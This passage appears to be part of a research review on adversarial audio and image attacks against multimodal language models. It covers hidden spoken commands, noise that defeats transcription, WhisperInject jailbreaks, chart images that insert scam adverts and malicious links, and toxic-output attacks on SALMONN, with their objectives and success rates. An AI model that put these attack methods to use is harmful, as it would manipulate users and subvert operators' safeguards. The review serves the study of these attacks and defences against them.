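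This attack garbles a transcript without determining its wording, so it disrupts a system more than it controls it. It also outperformed a standard gradient attack that had access to the entire recording. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the language model's predictions, but the recording already contained every word the language model was predicting, so the gradient attack probably had not reached its full strength.

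Hearing also differs from sight in that a loud sound can cover quieter ones close to it in pitch and time, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. An attacker can therefore hide fairly large changes under loud speech, while much smaller ones may stand out during a pause. The usual limit on how much each audio sample can change doesn't account for masking, and Xie and colleagues point out that such limits are a poor guide to what people can hear.

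The most important difference for interpreting these attacks is how developers train the encoders. Many audio-language models take their encoder from a speech recogniser. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the encoder from a version of Whisper. Training on transcription rewards an encoder for producing vectors that identify the spoken words, so audio tokens are closely tied to words. An attacker can exploit this by making the encoder produce the vectors of a sentence nobody said. Hidden words are therefore the first explanation to check when a strange noise controls an audio-language model.

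### Hidden commands for audio-language models

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used this route against Qwen2-Audio. They had a speech synthesiser say a phrase, passed the result through the encoder and stored the vectors. They then looked for a single noise that would make the encoder produce similar vectors when added to any recording. For each recording, they minimised

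(1/L) Σₜ ( 1 − cos(Aₜ, Bₜ) )

Aₜ is the encoder's vector for frame t of the altered recording, Bₜ is the vector for the same frame of the synthesised phrase, L is the number of frames, and cos is cosine similarity. The sum is zero when every vector points in the same direction as its counterpart. The calculation does not involve the language model, so an attacker needs only the encoder. A company may have taken its encoder from an open model even if the rest of its system is secret.

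Because Ziv and colleagues were matching sound to sound, they did not face the modality gap that had hindered similar attempts with images.

They made one noise for each of three phrases, with an amplitude limit of 0.02, and tested each noise on three sets of 1,000 new recordings. A trial succeeded if Qwen2-Audio's transcription matched the phrase exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted similar spellings. The average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", while random noise never succeeded.

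Ziv and colleagues describe these results as hijacking the model's behaviour, but they tested only whether the model wrote down the phrase. This is a content attack designed to hide words. Whether an assistant would then unlock a door depends on how it responds to the phrase spoken aloud.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also attacked Qwen2-Audio, but they optimised the noise through the whole model to produce a chosen output. The target outputs were "Hey Qwen" and two longer versions that added a request to delete calendar events or send money. Noises of two and four seconds, played to the model with no other input, produced the exact text in every trial, even when their amplitude was limited to 0.01.

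These outputs are things a user would say to an assistant. The model may have processed the noise as speech and repeated it, although the optimisation rewarded only the output, so the noise did not have to resemble speech to the encoder. As with the encoder attack, the experiment did not test whether an assistant would carry out the request.

Sadasivan and colleagues then played the noise through a laptop's speaker and recorded it on an iPhone. A speaker, a room and a microphone all change a sound, and noise that was optimised without accounting for these changes failed completely. To make the noise more robust, the researchers distorted it at random during optimisation. With time shifts and other noise added, the success rate stayed at 0%. Time shifts combined with blanking out random frequency bands raised it to 70%, and all three distortions raised it to 100%.

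Each of these percentages comes from ten outputs sampled with different random seeds, using one laptop model and one phone model. They show that a physical attack is possible, but not how reliable it would be in other rooms or with other devices. The noise for "Hey Qwen" still worked every time when the researchers added a written instruction telling the model to ignore background noise.

### Replies that don't end

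The burst that silences Whisper makes the model output its end marker first. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did the opposite, altering a user's speech so that a model delays the end of its reply and wastes its operator's computing power. They attacked LFM2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio, three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They limited the amplitude of their changes to just 0.0001 and altered the recording only while someone was speaking.

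A trial succeeded if the reply reached the researchers' cap of 1,024 tokens. This happened in 87% of trials on LFM2.5-Audio, 84% on Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% on Qwen2-Audio. LFM2.5-Audio's average reply length rose from 198 tokens to 942, while random noise made almost no difference.

The altered recordings lengthened replies largely by adding silence between fragments of speech, and the models did not say much more than usual. When Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the text of these replies with that of normal ones, the average score for preserving content and quality was 4.75 out of 5. The perturbations seem to interfere with the mechanism that ends a reply, since a model following an instruction to talk for longer would presumably have added words. Removing the part of the loss that penalised the end marker cut the success rate from 84% to 12%. The perturbations also worked poorly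 on models they were not made for, with success rates of 7% to 13%.

This experiment shows that not every audio attack relies on hidden words. The control is very limited, since the attacker decides how long the model runs but not what it says.

### A harmless question with a harmful answer

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested whether a recording of harmless words could make a model give a harmful answer. The attack, WhisperInject, starts with a recording of a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?" For each dangerous request in a standard test set, the attacker first searches for a harmful reply that the target model can produce. The attacker then alters the recording, without adding the dangerous request to it, until the model gives that reply.

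The researchers tried this on five open models, with full access to the weights. They had three automated judges assess the replies, and the judges often disagreed. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, while LlamaGuard and JailbreakEval classify the reply as harmful or not. With 100 requests from the test set JailbreakBench, the success rates were:

| Model | StrongREJECT | LlamaGuard | JailbreakEval |
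|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 61% | 84% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 55% | 81% | 64% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 34% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemma-3n (4B) | 48% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemma-3n (2B) | 34% | 73% | 50% |
| Average | 46% | 75% | 59% |

On a smaller set of 23 requests from another collection, AdvBench, the averages ranged from 71% to 81%. For three of the models, human readers judged 78.3% of the replies to these requests harmful.

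In a separate listening test, five people each heard 66 altered recordings and reported what the voice said. Without being told what to expect, they answered correctly all 330 times. However, the recordings contained only two different phrases, so a listener could have guessed the rest after the first few. The test also did not measure whether the recordings sounded normal. The amplitude limit was 0.2, ten times the limit in the encoder attack, and the paper acknowledges that the distortion may be noticeable. A listener might well notice it without suspecting that the model would respond with anything other than a weather report.

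The harmful replies are long and detailed, but the attack may not involve much general control. The researchers optimised each recording for one particular reply, so the attack resembles those that make a model output a chosen string. It worked best when the model could already produce the reply. On Phi-4-Multimodal, the success rate was 69.6% with replies found in the model's own output and 17.4% with harmful replies written by a different model. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the difference was smaller, 87.0% against 65.2%. The researchers did not control for reply length, which may account for part of the difference.

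The results also do not show whether the models responded as though they had heard the dangerous request, or whether the altered sound made the reply more likely without conveying any request. The researchers did not run the recordings through a separate speech recogniser, which could have helped to show whether they contained hidden words.

### Spoken requests and concealed instructions

Some spoken attacks on audio-language models are not adversarial in the sense used here. A person or a speech synthesiser can read a manipulative prompt aloud, and the model may comply as it would with typed text. This is persuasion in ordinary language, which any listener could transcribe, so its success is not evidence that audio can control a model without words.

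Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches. They took two text attacks that make chatbots write at great length, converted them to speech and played them to the same models. On LFM2.5-Audio, the spoken attacks reached the length cap in 34% and 29% of trials, compared with 87% for the perturbations. On Fun-Audio-Chat, the figures were 36% and 48%, compared with 84%. An optimised perturbation that leaves the user's words intact can therefore prolong a reply more effectively than wording written to do so, although that wording was designed for text models.

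Some recent work combines the two by hiding an instruction in sound that people do not recognise as speech. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) concerns AI agents that take spoken input and carry out actions. The attacker adds a signal to the user's speech and the surrounding sound, intending people to dismiss the mixture as harmless noise while the agent extracts a command from it. The paper attributes this weakness to current models' ability to recover instructions from signals that people miss. If that is right, the attack depends on hidden words rather than on embeddings without a verbal meaning.

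*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) alters recordings in two ways, by adding noise and by reshaping the existing sound through convolution, the operation that describes how a room's echoes alter a voice. Another language model judges whether the reply clearly shows the intended behaviour, so the attack can succeed without producing an exact sentence. This tests a behaviour attack better than matching a transcript does, but it still examines only the reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a transcription and the assistant answers "Sure. Delete all emails." The assistant could be accepting an order or transcribing one, and only its next actions would show which.

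## The view that the input is a prompt with no text equivalent

Images reach a language model as vectors that typed text cannot produce. Some researchers therefore regard an adversarial image as a kind of prompt that has no text equivalent but steers the model as a typed instruction would.

### Prompts made of vectors

The comparison between images and prompts predates the attacks. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, classed the vectors made from an image as a continuous prompt, a category that includes soft prompts. In 2023, Qi and colleagues called the optimisation of an adversarial input "technically identical to prompt tuning".

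*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives a reason to expect soft prompts to be at least as powerful as text. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors all match real words, so a search over all vectors covers every text of the same length and much more. The argument only partly applies to images, because an encoder and projector may be unable to produce the vectors of a given sentence.

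In a small enough model, researchers can compare a soft prompt with every text prompt of the same length. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every degree of bias. They then looked for a prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The only "words" are heads and tails, so there are 64 text prefixes of length six, and the researchers tried them all. None made the network predict as well as possible, but a soft prefix of six vectors did.

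The text prefixes were too short to hold the prediction at 0.2. After k heads in n flips, an ideal predictor trained on these coins gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. With six flips, one head gives 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, so no six-flip prefix gives 0.2, and the prediction keeps shifting as new flips arrive. A prefix of 998 flips with 199 heads gives exactly 0.2 and hardly shifts afterwards. Genewein and colleagues argue that a long enough text prefix is nearly optimal for any single task that the training covered. The soft prefix therefore used six positions to produce a behaviour that text could also produce with many more.

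Soft prefixes also made an untrained Transformer predict fairly well on sequences no longer than those used to tune the prefixes. An untrained network has learned nothing that would help it follow an instruction, so vectors can evidently steer a network without being a prompt in the ordinary sense.

### An instruction hidden in a stock chart

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the comparison with soft prompts to develop an attack on ordinary users. Outsiders can't normally submit vectors to somebody else's chatbot, but they can publish an image, which the chatbot will convert into vectors when a user asks about it.

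Their perturbations, which they call meta-instructions, change how a model answers questions about a picture while the answers continue to make sense. In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a share price that falls sharply at the end, and asks how the drop could affect investor confidence. With the unaltered chart, LLaVA replies that confidence could suffer. With a perturbation intended to add a positive spin, it describes the fall as an opportunity to buy at a lower price. Other perturbations make it promote Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme, or refer the user to a malicious web address. The replies still discuss the falling price, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

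Zhang and colleagues express the two aims as conditions on the reply y:

α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1

Here z is the property the attacker wants, such as a positive spin, p is the user's question and x is the picture. α equals 1 if the reply has the property, and β equals 1 if the reply is an appropriate answer to the question about the picture. An image that makes the model repeat one fixed sentence may produce a reply with the property, but the sentence usually won't be an appropriate answer.

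To obtain training answers that met both conditions, the researchers gave ChatGPT a picture and a label for its subject, and asked for 100 questions about the picture. They then had ChatGPT answer the questions while following a written instruction, such as to give the answers a positive spin. Automated classifiers checked the answers, and the researchers generated a new set if fewer than 80% had the desired property. They used 40% of the questions and answers to optimise the picture and the rest to test it.

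The optimisation makes the attacked model more likely to reply with ChatGPT's answers. Because those answers already meet both conditions, the loss needs no separate term for each. The method is close to Behaviour Matching, but a more capable model writes the targets. Zhang and colleagues' method can in principle produce behaviour that the attacked model does not show when asked, whereas Prompt Matching is designed only to copy a text prompt's effect.

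### How often the hidden instructions worked

Zhang and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. They used 15 photographs, 12 desired properties and a perturbation budget of 32/255. For comparison, they gave each model the unaltered photographs with the same kind of written instruction that ChatGPT had followed.

The three figures in each cell below are the percentages of replies that had the property with the unaltered picture alone, with the unaltered picture and a typed instruction, and with the altered picture and no typed instruction.

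| Desired property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Neutral | 66 / 78 / 70 | 84 / 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 / 83 |
| In English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| In Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| In French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
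| Formal | 99 / 100 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 13 / 98 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Malicious web address | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The images had mixed results compared with typed instructions, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable for all 12 properties. The images beat text at inserting advertisements and web addresses in all three models, and at producing Spanish and French in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They were worse than text at making LLaVA's answers positive, and they hardly affected how often its answers were negative. The results for English and formal replies reveal little because the models nearly always replied that way already.

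ChatGPT judged about 96% of the replies relevant to the question and the picture, but it judged none relevant when the researchers made the images with the method of Qi and colleagues. The perturbations were fairly strong, though. With half the perturbation budget, the share of positive replies from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for unaltered pictures.

### Spanish by image and by text

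The results for Spanish and French are the main evidence that an image can do something text can't. Typed instructions made LLaVA reply in Spanish 1% of the time and in French 8%, while altered images raised these figures to 21% and 31%. Zhang and colleagues write that their images "unlock" outputs that the model never produces in response to text. Their own figures show that text occasionally works, so "never" is too strong, but the difference is large.

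They suggest that training Llama 2 further to answer questions about images, which produced LLaVA, may have suppressed some of its ability to follow instructions. The altered image, acting as a soft prompt, may recover that ability.

Research on a different version, LLaVA-1.5, makes this plausible. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) asked questions in many languages, once with a picture and once with a written description of it. In the two LLaVA-1.5 models they tested, the picture lowered the share of replies in the user's language by 6 to 19 percentage points compared with the description. They traced the problem to the language model and partly repaired it by adding a vector to that model's internal activations. They computed the vector by subtracting the activations for an English sentence from those for the same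 sentence in the user's language.

The missing ability was therefore still present in the model, and the difference between two ordinary sentences was enough to restore some of it. An adversarial image might have much the same effect. Its visual tokens would then match no words, but words could still define the change they caused inside the model.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not rule out that some other text would have worked. They tried one English instruction for each property, and did not ask the question in Spanish, write the instruction in Spanish or begin with a few Spanish answers. They optimised each image on dozens of examples of the desired behaviour, so the comparison is partly between a single instruction and a long search, not just between text and images.

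The models were also poor at following instructions. Asking InstructBLIP to be formal cut its share of formal replies from 94% to 13%, and asking it to be negative cut negative replies from 26% to 2%. Its failure to speak Spanish on request is therefore weak evidence of what text in general can do. MiniGPT-4 did follow typed instructions to use Spanish and French, and the images had almost no advantage there. But the images produced a political slant in MiniGPT-4 about twice as often as typed instructions did, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain every difference.

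In their other example, Zhang and colleagues say their images made LLaVA talk like Harry Potter when text could not. However, the conversation they print comes from MiniGPT-4, and they give no success rate. In that conversation, the model answers a typed request by saying it can't mimic individuals. With the altered picture of a lake, it calls the place "Hogwarts lake" and makes up a web link for visitors. This reply refers to the books more than it imitates how the character speaks.

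The desired behaviours also came from words. ChatGPT produced the Spanish training answers by following a typed instruction, so the image's effect has a text equivalent for ChatGPT. If the conjecture about suppressed abilities is right, Llama 2 would probably have followed the instruction too, and the image would stand in for an ordinary sentence that LLaVA no longer follows. Zhang and colleagues often describe the perturbation as encoding a written instruction, which fits the idea of hidden content about as well as it fits the idea of a prompt with no text equivalent.

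### What would count as having no text equivalent

A behaviour that is easy to describe can still lack a text equivalent in a particular model, if no text makes that model behave that way. Replying in Spanish might be an example for LLaVA. A stronger claim would be that nobody can describe the behaviour at all, but none of Zhang and colleagues' 12 properties is close to indescribable.

To support even the weaker claim, an image would need to act like a prompt, with a consistent effect across many new questions, and not just trigger a few odd replies. Researchers would then have to search for a text with the same effect on the same model, using as much effort as they had spent on the image. The search should include other languages, worked examples and meaningless strings of tokens. It should compare the probabilities of possible replies as well as the replies themselves.

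One way to do this would be to run Prompt Matching in reverse, starting with the image and optimising a text to reproduce its effect. If longer texts reproduced the effect more and more closely, the image would seem to be a compressed version of something text can also do. The case for a prompt with no text equivalent would be much stronger if the texts stopped improving while their effect was still far from the image's.

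Even a thorough search could miss the right text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length can make a given model perform a given task to a given standard. The problem is NP-complete even when the task is a single question and answer, so no known method can solve it quickly in every case. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and particular searches may still be easy.

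Yu and colleagues also prove that, for certain lists of questions, no model with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers just by changing a text prompt of limited length. Earlier proofs had shown that soft prompts can make suitable models reproduce any finite set of answers. Intuitively, text falls short because, when the answers are arbitrary and unrelated, a long enough list of questions has more possible sets of answers than there are prompts within the length limit.

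An image that made a model give hundreds of arbitrary answers might have no text equivalent of a given length. But that behaviour would resemble a memorised list more than an instruction, and a longer text could include the whole list. For a finite behaviour like this, "no text equivalent" has to mean none below a certain length, or none that fits in the model's context. The question is then one of capacity, that is, how much an image can specify compared with a text of the same length.

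### Replies open to the view's holders

Defenders of the view can answer that the written description of the target is part of the researchers' method, and the model never receives it. Zhang and colleagues optimised their images on complete answers, which contain many details of tone and content that the phrase "positive spin" leaves out. An image could reproduce some details that a text prompt with the same general aim might miss.

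*VISOR* offers a better example, because its images imitate steering vectors rather than particular sentences. Some were meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the more sycophantic of two answers. On LLaVA-1.5, the image lowered the average score from 69.1 to 39.3, while a typed instruction to be independent and truthful lowered it only to 67.4. On Idefics2, the image lowered the score from 75.5 to 39.4, and the typed instruction had almost no effect.

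The text comparison is still weak because the researchers tried only one typed instruction for each direction of each behaviour. For some behaviours, text did about as well as the image. To make LLaVA-1.5 refuse more requests, the typed instruction raised the score from 64.3 to 82.4, and the image raised it to 83.1. The steering vectors came from contrasting examples of behaviours that people had already named, so the target had a verbal description even though the loss did not contain it.

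Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic, adding a steering vector almost surely puts a model in internal states that no text prompt can produce exactly. The possible prompts are countable, while the possible states form a continuum, so a steered state has essentially no chance of matching one that a prompt produces. The theorem does not cover images, but similar reasoning suggests that visual tokens would also lead to states that text can't reproduce.

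But the same would be true of an ordinary photograph. A state that no text produces exactly can also be close enough to one that text does produce for the model to give the same reply. Mishra and colleagues themselves found that text could stop a model from refusing harmful requests, as steering does, while its internal states remained very different from the steered ones. Text can therefore match an input's effect on behaviour even when it can't reproduce the internal states.

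Defenders of this view could instead claim only that people cannot find a text with the same effect. That would still matter to a company that screens typed instructions, because an attacker needs only an input that works, even if some undiscovered sentence would work too. Qi and colleagues came closer than Zhang and colleagues to testing this weaker claim. They optimised a text of 32 tokens, the number of visual tokens an image occupies in MiniGPT-4, on the same 66 sentences as their images, using about 12 times as much computation. With the best text, MiniGPT-4 complied with 24.0% of requests about violence and crime, less than half the share it complied with when given an ordinary picture. With an image they could alter without limit, it complied with 84.0%. The text raised compliance with requests for disinformation from 48.9% to 68.9%, while the image raised it to 91.1%. Qi and colleagues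 caution that better methods of searching for text may narrow the gap.

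## The view that the input carries hidden words or content

An adversarial image or audio clip may control a model because it contains words or objects that people miss. If so, the perturbation is a content attack, even when the model seems to be following an instruction.

### What a speech recogniser heard in the noise

In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) looked for hidden words by running a speech recogniser on their recordings during optimisation. They attacked SALMONN-7B, an open audio-language model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. SALMONN passes each recording through Whisper's encoder, which captures speech, and BEATs, which captures sounds in general. A trained component then merges the two outputs into audio tokens for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with weak safety training.

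The researchers started from a song and four clips of people talking. They altered each recording to make SALMONN more likely to produce the 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues had used for images. They played the altered recordings alongside harmful requests that SALMONN normally refuses, and another language model judged whether the replies were toxic. They did 178 runs, varying the recording and the limit on the perturbation. The best recordings drew toxic replies to 65% of requests aimed at the groups that the 66 sentences attack, while SALMONN could usually still answer simple reasoning questions.

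Throughout each run, they logged Whisper's transcript of the recording and the five sound labels that BEATs rated most likely. When they set no limit on the changes, the transcripts often turned into hostile speech in the first person. The transcripts of two recordings changed as follows:

| Rounds of optimisation | Song | Boy asking a question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Perfect love" | Asks which mountain is the highest in the world |
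| 10 | Speaker would like to get angry with a man | Asks which mountain is the hardest |
| 100 | Speaker declares himself a bigot | Calls food the hottest mountain |
| 250 | Garbled first-person speech with an insult | Calls food a growing hate in the world |
| 500 | Speaker insults himself and another man | Calls humans a growing hate in the world |
| 1,000 | Speaker is thinking about something | Nonsense about hay and a wall |

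At some points, the success rate jumped just as the transcript became especially unpleasant. "Speech" also appeared among the likely sound labels. This is weak evidence for clips that contained talking from the start, but every label first logged for the song was a type of music. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the most effective perturbations put linguistic features into the sound. This is plausible, since a chatbot given hateful speech may well continue in the same tone, and the optimisation rewarded any sound that made hateful sentences more likely.

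The logs don't fit this explanation perfectly, though. The researchers found that the song worked best after 1,000 rounds of optimisation, and by then its transcript was harmless. The boy's question worked best after 500 rounds, when its transcript was most hostile.

Hidden speech should also keep working when the rest of the recording changes. Gupta and colleagues tested this by optimising a one-second burst of noise to work in front of four of the recordings, then placing it in front of the fifth. They held out each recording in turn, and the bursts succeeded in 28.3% of trials on average, ranging from 20.0% to 36.7% by recording. Unoptimised random noise succeeded in 8%. A burst trained on all five recordings and played by itself succeeded in 40%, and it also drew toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts. But this generality does not prove that these bursts contain words, because the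 burst that silences Whisper also works across recordings and has no spoken equivalent.

The success rate also depended on the starting sound. It passed 30% when the optimisation began from random noise, and the transcript became repetitive and increasingly negative. When the optimisation began from silence, the rate never passed 10%, and the transcript remained "you" for all 1,000 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the attack may need some initial structure that it can turn into a negative meaning.

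A simpler explanation is that silence is a bad starting point for gradient descent. The energy in a spectrogram depends on the square of the sound's amplitude, so near zero a small change has almost no effect and the gradient is of little use. The loss for the silent recording did not fall, so this run may be better evidence about the optimiser than about meaning.

### Attacks that left the transcript unchanged

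Another result from the same experiments is evidence against hidden words. Gupta and colleagues also made perturbations meant to be hard to notice, including some with an amplitude limit of 0.001 or less, which people can't hear. Whisper still transcribed these recordings correctly, and the sound labels did not change. Yet the researchers report success rates of 7% to 40%, and one inaudible perturbation of the boy's question succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with only 33.3% for the same clip without any limit.

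That range runs from no better than random noise to far above it. Gupta and colleagues also tried adding a snippet of a hundredth of a second, or 160 audio samples, to the start of a recording. The snippet is too short to contain a spoken word, yet it succeeded in 16.7% of trials when placed before the song, about twice the rate for random noise. They accept that an attack can work without hidden hostile speech in the transcript.

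Both findings are limited because SALMONN's language model, Vicuna, never receives the transcript. Whisper's decoder produces the transcript from the encoder's vectors. SALMONN uses only the encoder, and Vicuna may interpret the sound differently from the decoder.

Whisper's decoder learned to produce plausible sentences, so it may generate fluent text from noise that only faintly resembles speech. A hostile transcript therefore doesn't prove that Vicuna received a hostile sentence. The decoder also outputs only the most probable words, so the vectors for a question about mountains could contain traces of other speech too weak to change the transcript but strong enough to affect Vicuna.

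Asking SALMONN itself to transcribe the recordings would be a closer test, because its answer would depend on the same audio tokens as its toxic replies. Researchers could also play it a spoken reading of the hostile transcripts. If ordinary speech worked as well as the noise, the words alone could explain the attack. Gupta and colleagues report neither test.

### Words that appear in pictures

Attacks on images do not usually produce readable text, but many of the patches that Bailey and colleagues trained to work anywhere in a picture contained visible words from the target sentence, such as "malware", "guide" and "download". One patch also contained what appears to be the Windows logo and a downward arrow, possibly a symbol for downloading. Nothing similar appeared in patches that stayed in one place, or even in whole images that the researchers could change without limit.

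Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch in a fixed position can exploit particular circuits in the model. A moving patch has to rely on features that the model interprets the same way wherever they appear, such as written words. Moving patches were also the hardest to disrupt with added noise or JPEG compression. The researchers suspect that the visible features were controlling the model, but they did not test whether a plain patch with the same words typed on it would work as well.

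Visible words explain some kinds of control better than others. Moving patches of one size made LLaVA produce the target sentence in 98% of trials, but patches of the same size never made it copy the user's request into a template. A picture can easily display a sentence for the model to repeat, but to make the model copy a request the user has not yet written, it would have to convey an instruction to copy. Small perturbations spread over the whole picture did make LLaVA copy requests, and Bailey and colleagues report no visible words in them. Any hidden instruction would have to be too faint for people to see, though tools for reading visual tokens might detect it.

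### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Hidden content can be a pattern that people wouldn't recognise as a word or an object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers use any pattern that helps them predict the right label, including patterns that people can't make out. A perturbation that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a cat may therefore work by adding real evidence of a cat, in a form that only the classifier uses.

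They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number, such as how furry it looks. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over images. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is also robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

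E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its meaning with a small change.

To show that perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They perturbed each training photograph until a classifier assigned it to a target category, then labelled it with that category. The resulting collection would look mislabelled to people, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". But a new classifier trained on it could sort unaltered photographs fairly well.

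The new classifier's accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the target categories at random and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule, such as always perturbing dogs towards the same other category. Training on the original photographs gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The fixed rule is the stricter test because a classifier that relied on the visible animal would consistently give the wrong answer. The new classifier could succeed only by learning from the perturbations, so these must have contained information about what the categories look like.

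The argument also helps explain transfer. Separately trained networks often learn the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns should fool more than one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, and the original attack most often fooled the designs that had learned most from them.

### Objections to the feature argument

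Some of the accuracy in the random version may have come from patterns that people can see, because an attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature and a new classifier may learn from it. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one such experiment to this effect. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the effect cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, because there the robust features point to the wrong category.

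Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can also work without useful features. He optimised each image to fool one classifier while ten others, trained separately for the same task, continued to label it correctly:

L( f, x, target ) + average of L( fᵢ, x, true label )

Here f is the classifier under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, and L is the loss. The resulting images fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time, almost as often as images with standard perturbations did. But they fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard ones. A classifier trained on these images, with the target categories as labels, got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right.

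Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say they never claimed that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They also think it supports their account of transfer, because a new network learned almost nothing about real photographs from the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks.

Another objection is that a pattern can help with one kind of training and be nearly useless for others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made pictures that contained only the non-robust features of a standard classifier, then trained networks on them in four ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on the original pictures. A network trained to match different views of the same picture kept only 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Li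 and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts.

Many encoders in vision-language models learned from captions rather than category labels, so an image hijack may not exploit the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in classifiers. However, Li and colleagues took their non-robust features from a classifier, so their result does not show that other encoders lack predictive patterns of their own.

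The distinction between meaningful and meaningless patterns may also be unclear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with patterns that people recognise, so a network responds to both. The paper also uses this link to make perturbations that transfer well.

### Whether people are sensitive to perturbations

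*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features in their judgements if they could recognise them. Experiments suggest that people already respond to adversarial perturbations, but only slightly.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw perturbed pictures very briefly and had to choose between two wrong categories. They tended to choose the category the perturbation targeted. A perturbation that only made the picture harder to see would not have favoured a particular answer.

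Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different category, and asked which looked more like one of those categories, for instance which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 on the 0–255 scale, people chose the version perturbed towards the named category in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so in 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable across nearly 400 participants and grew with the size of the perturbation.

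Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. That supports the idea that perturbations contain real content, but the effect on people is tiny, and they had to choose an answer even if they saw no cat. People made relatively few errors in a separate test where they classified single perturbed images.

Other studies disagree about how much people and machines have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a machine will give an image, for images from static-like patterns to photographs. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the agreement is weak, partly reflects guesses based on features such as colour, and falls almost to chance under stricter controls. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*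 (2020), pictures designed to affect monkeys' neurons often changed how people categorised them, but those designed to fool ordinary image networks generally did not.

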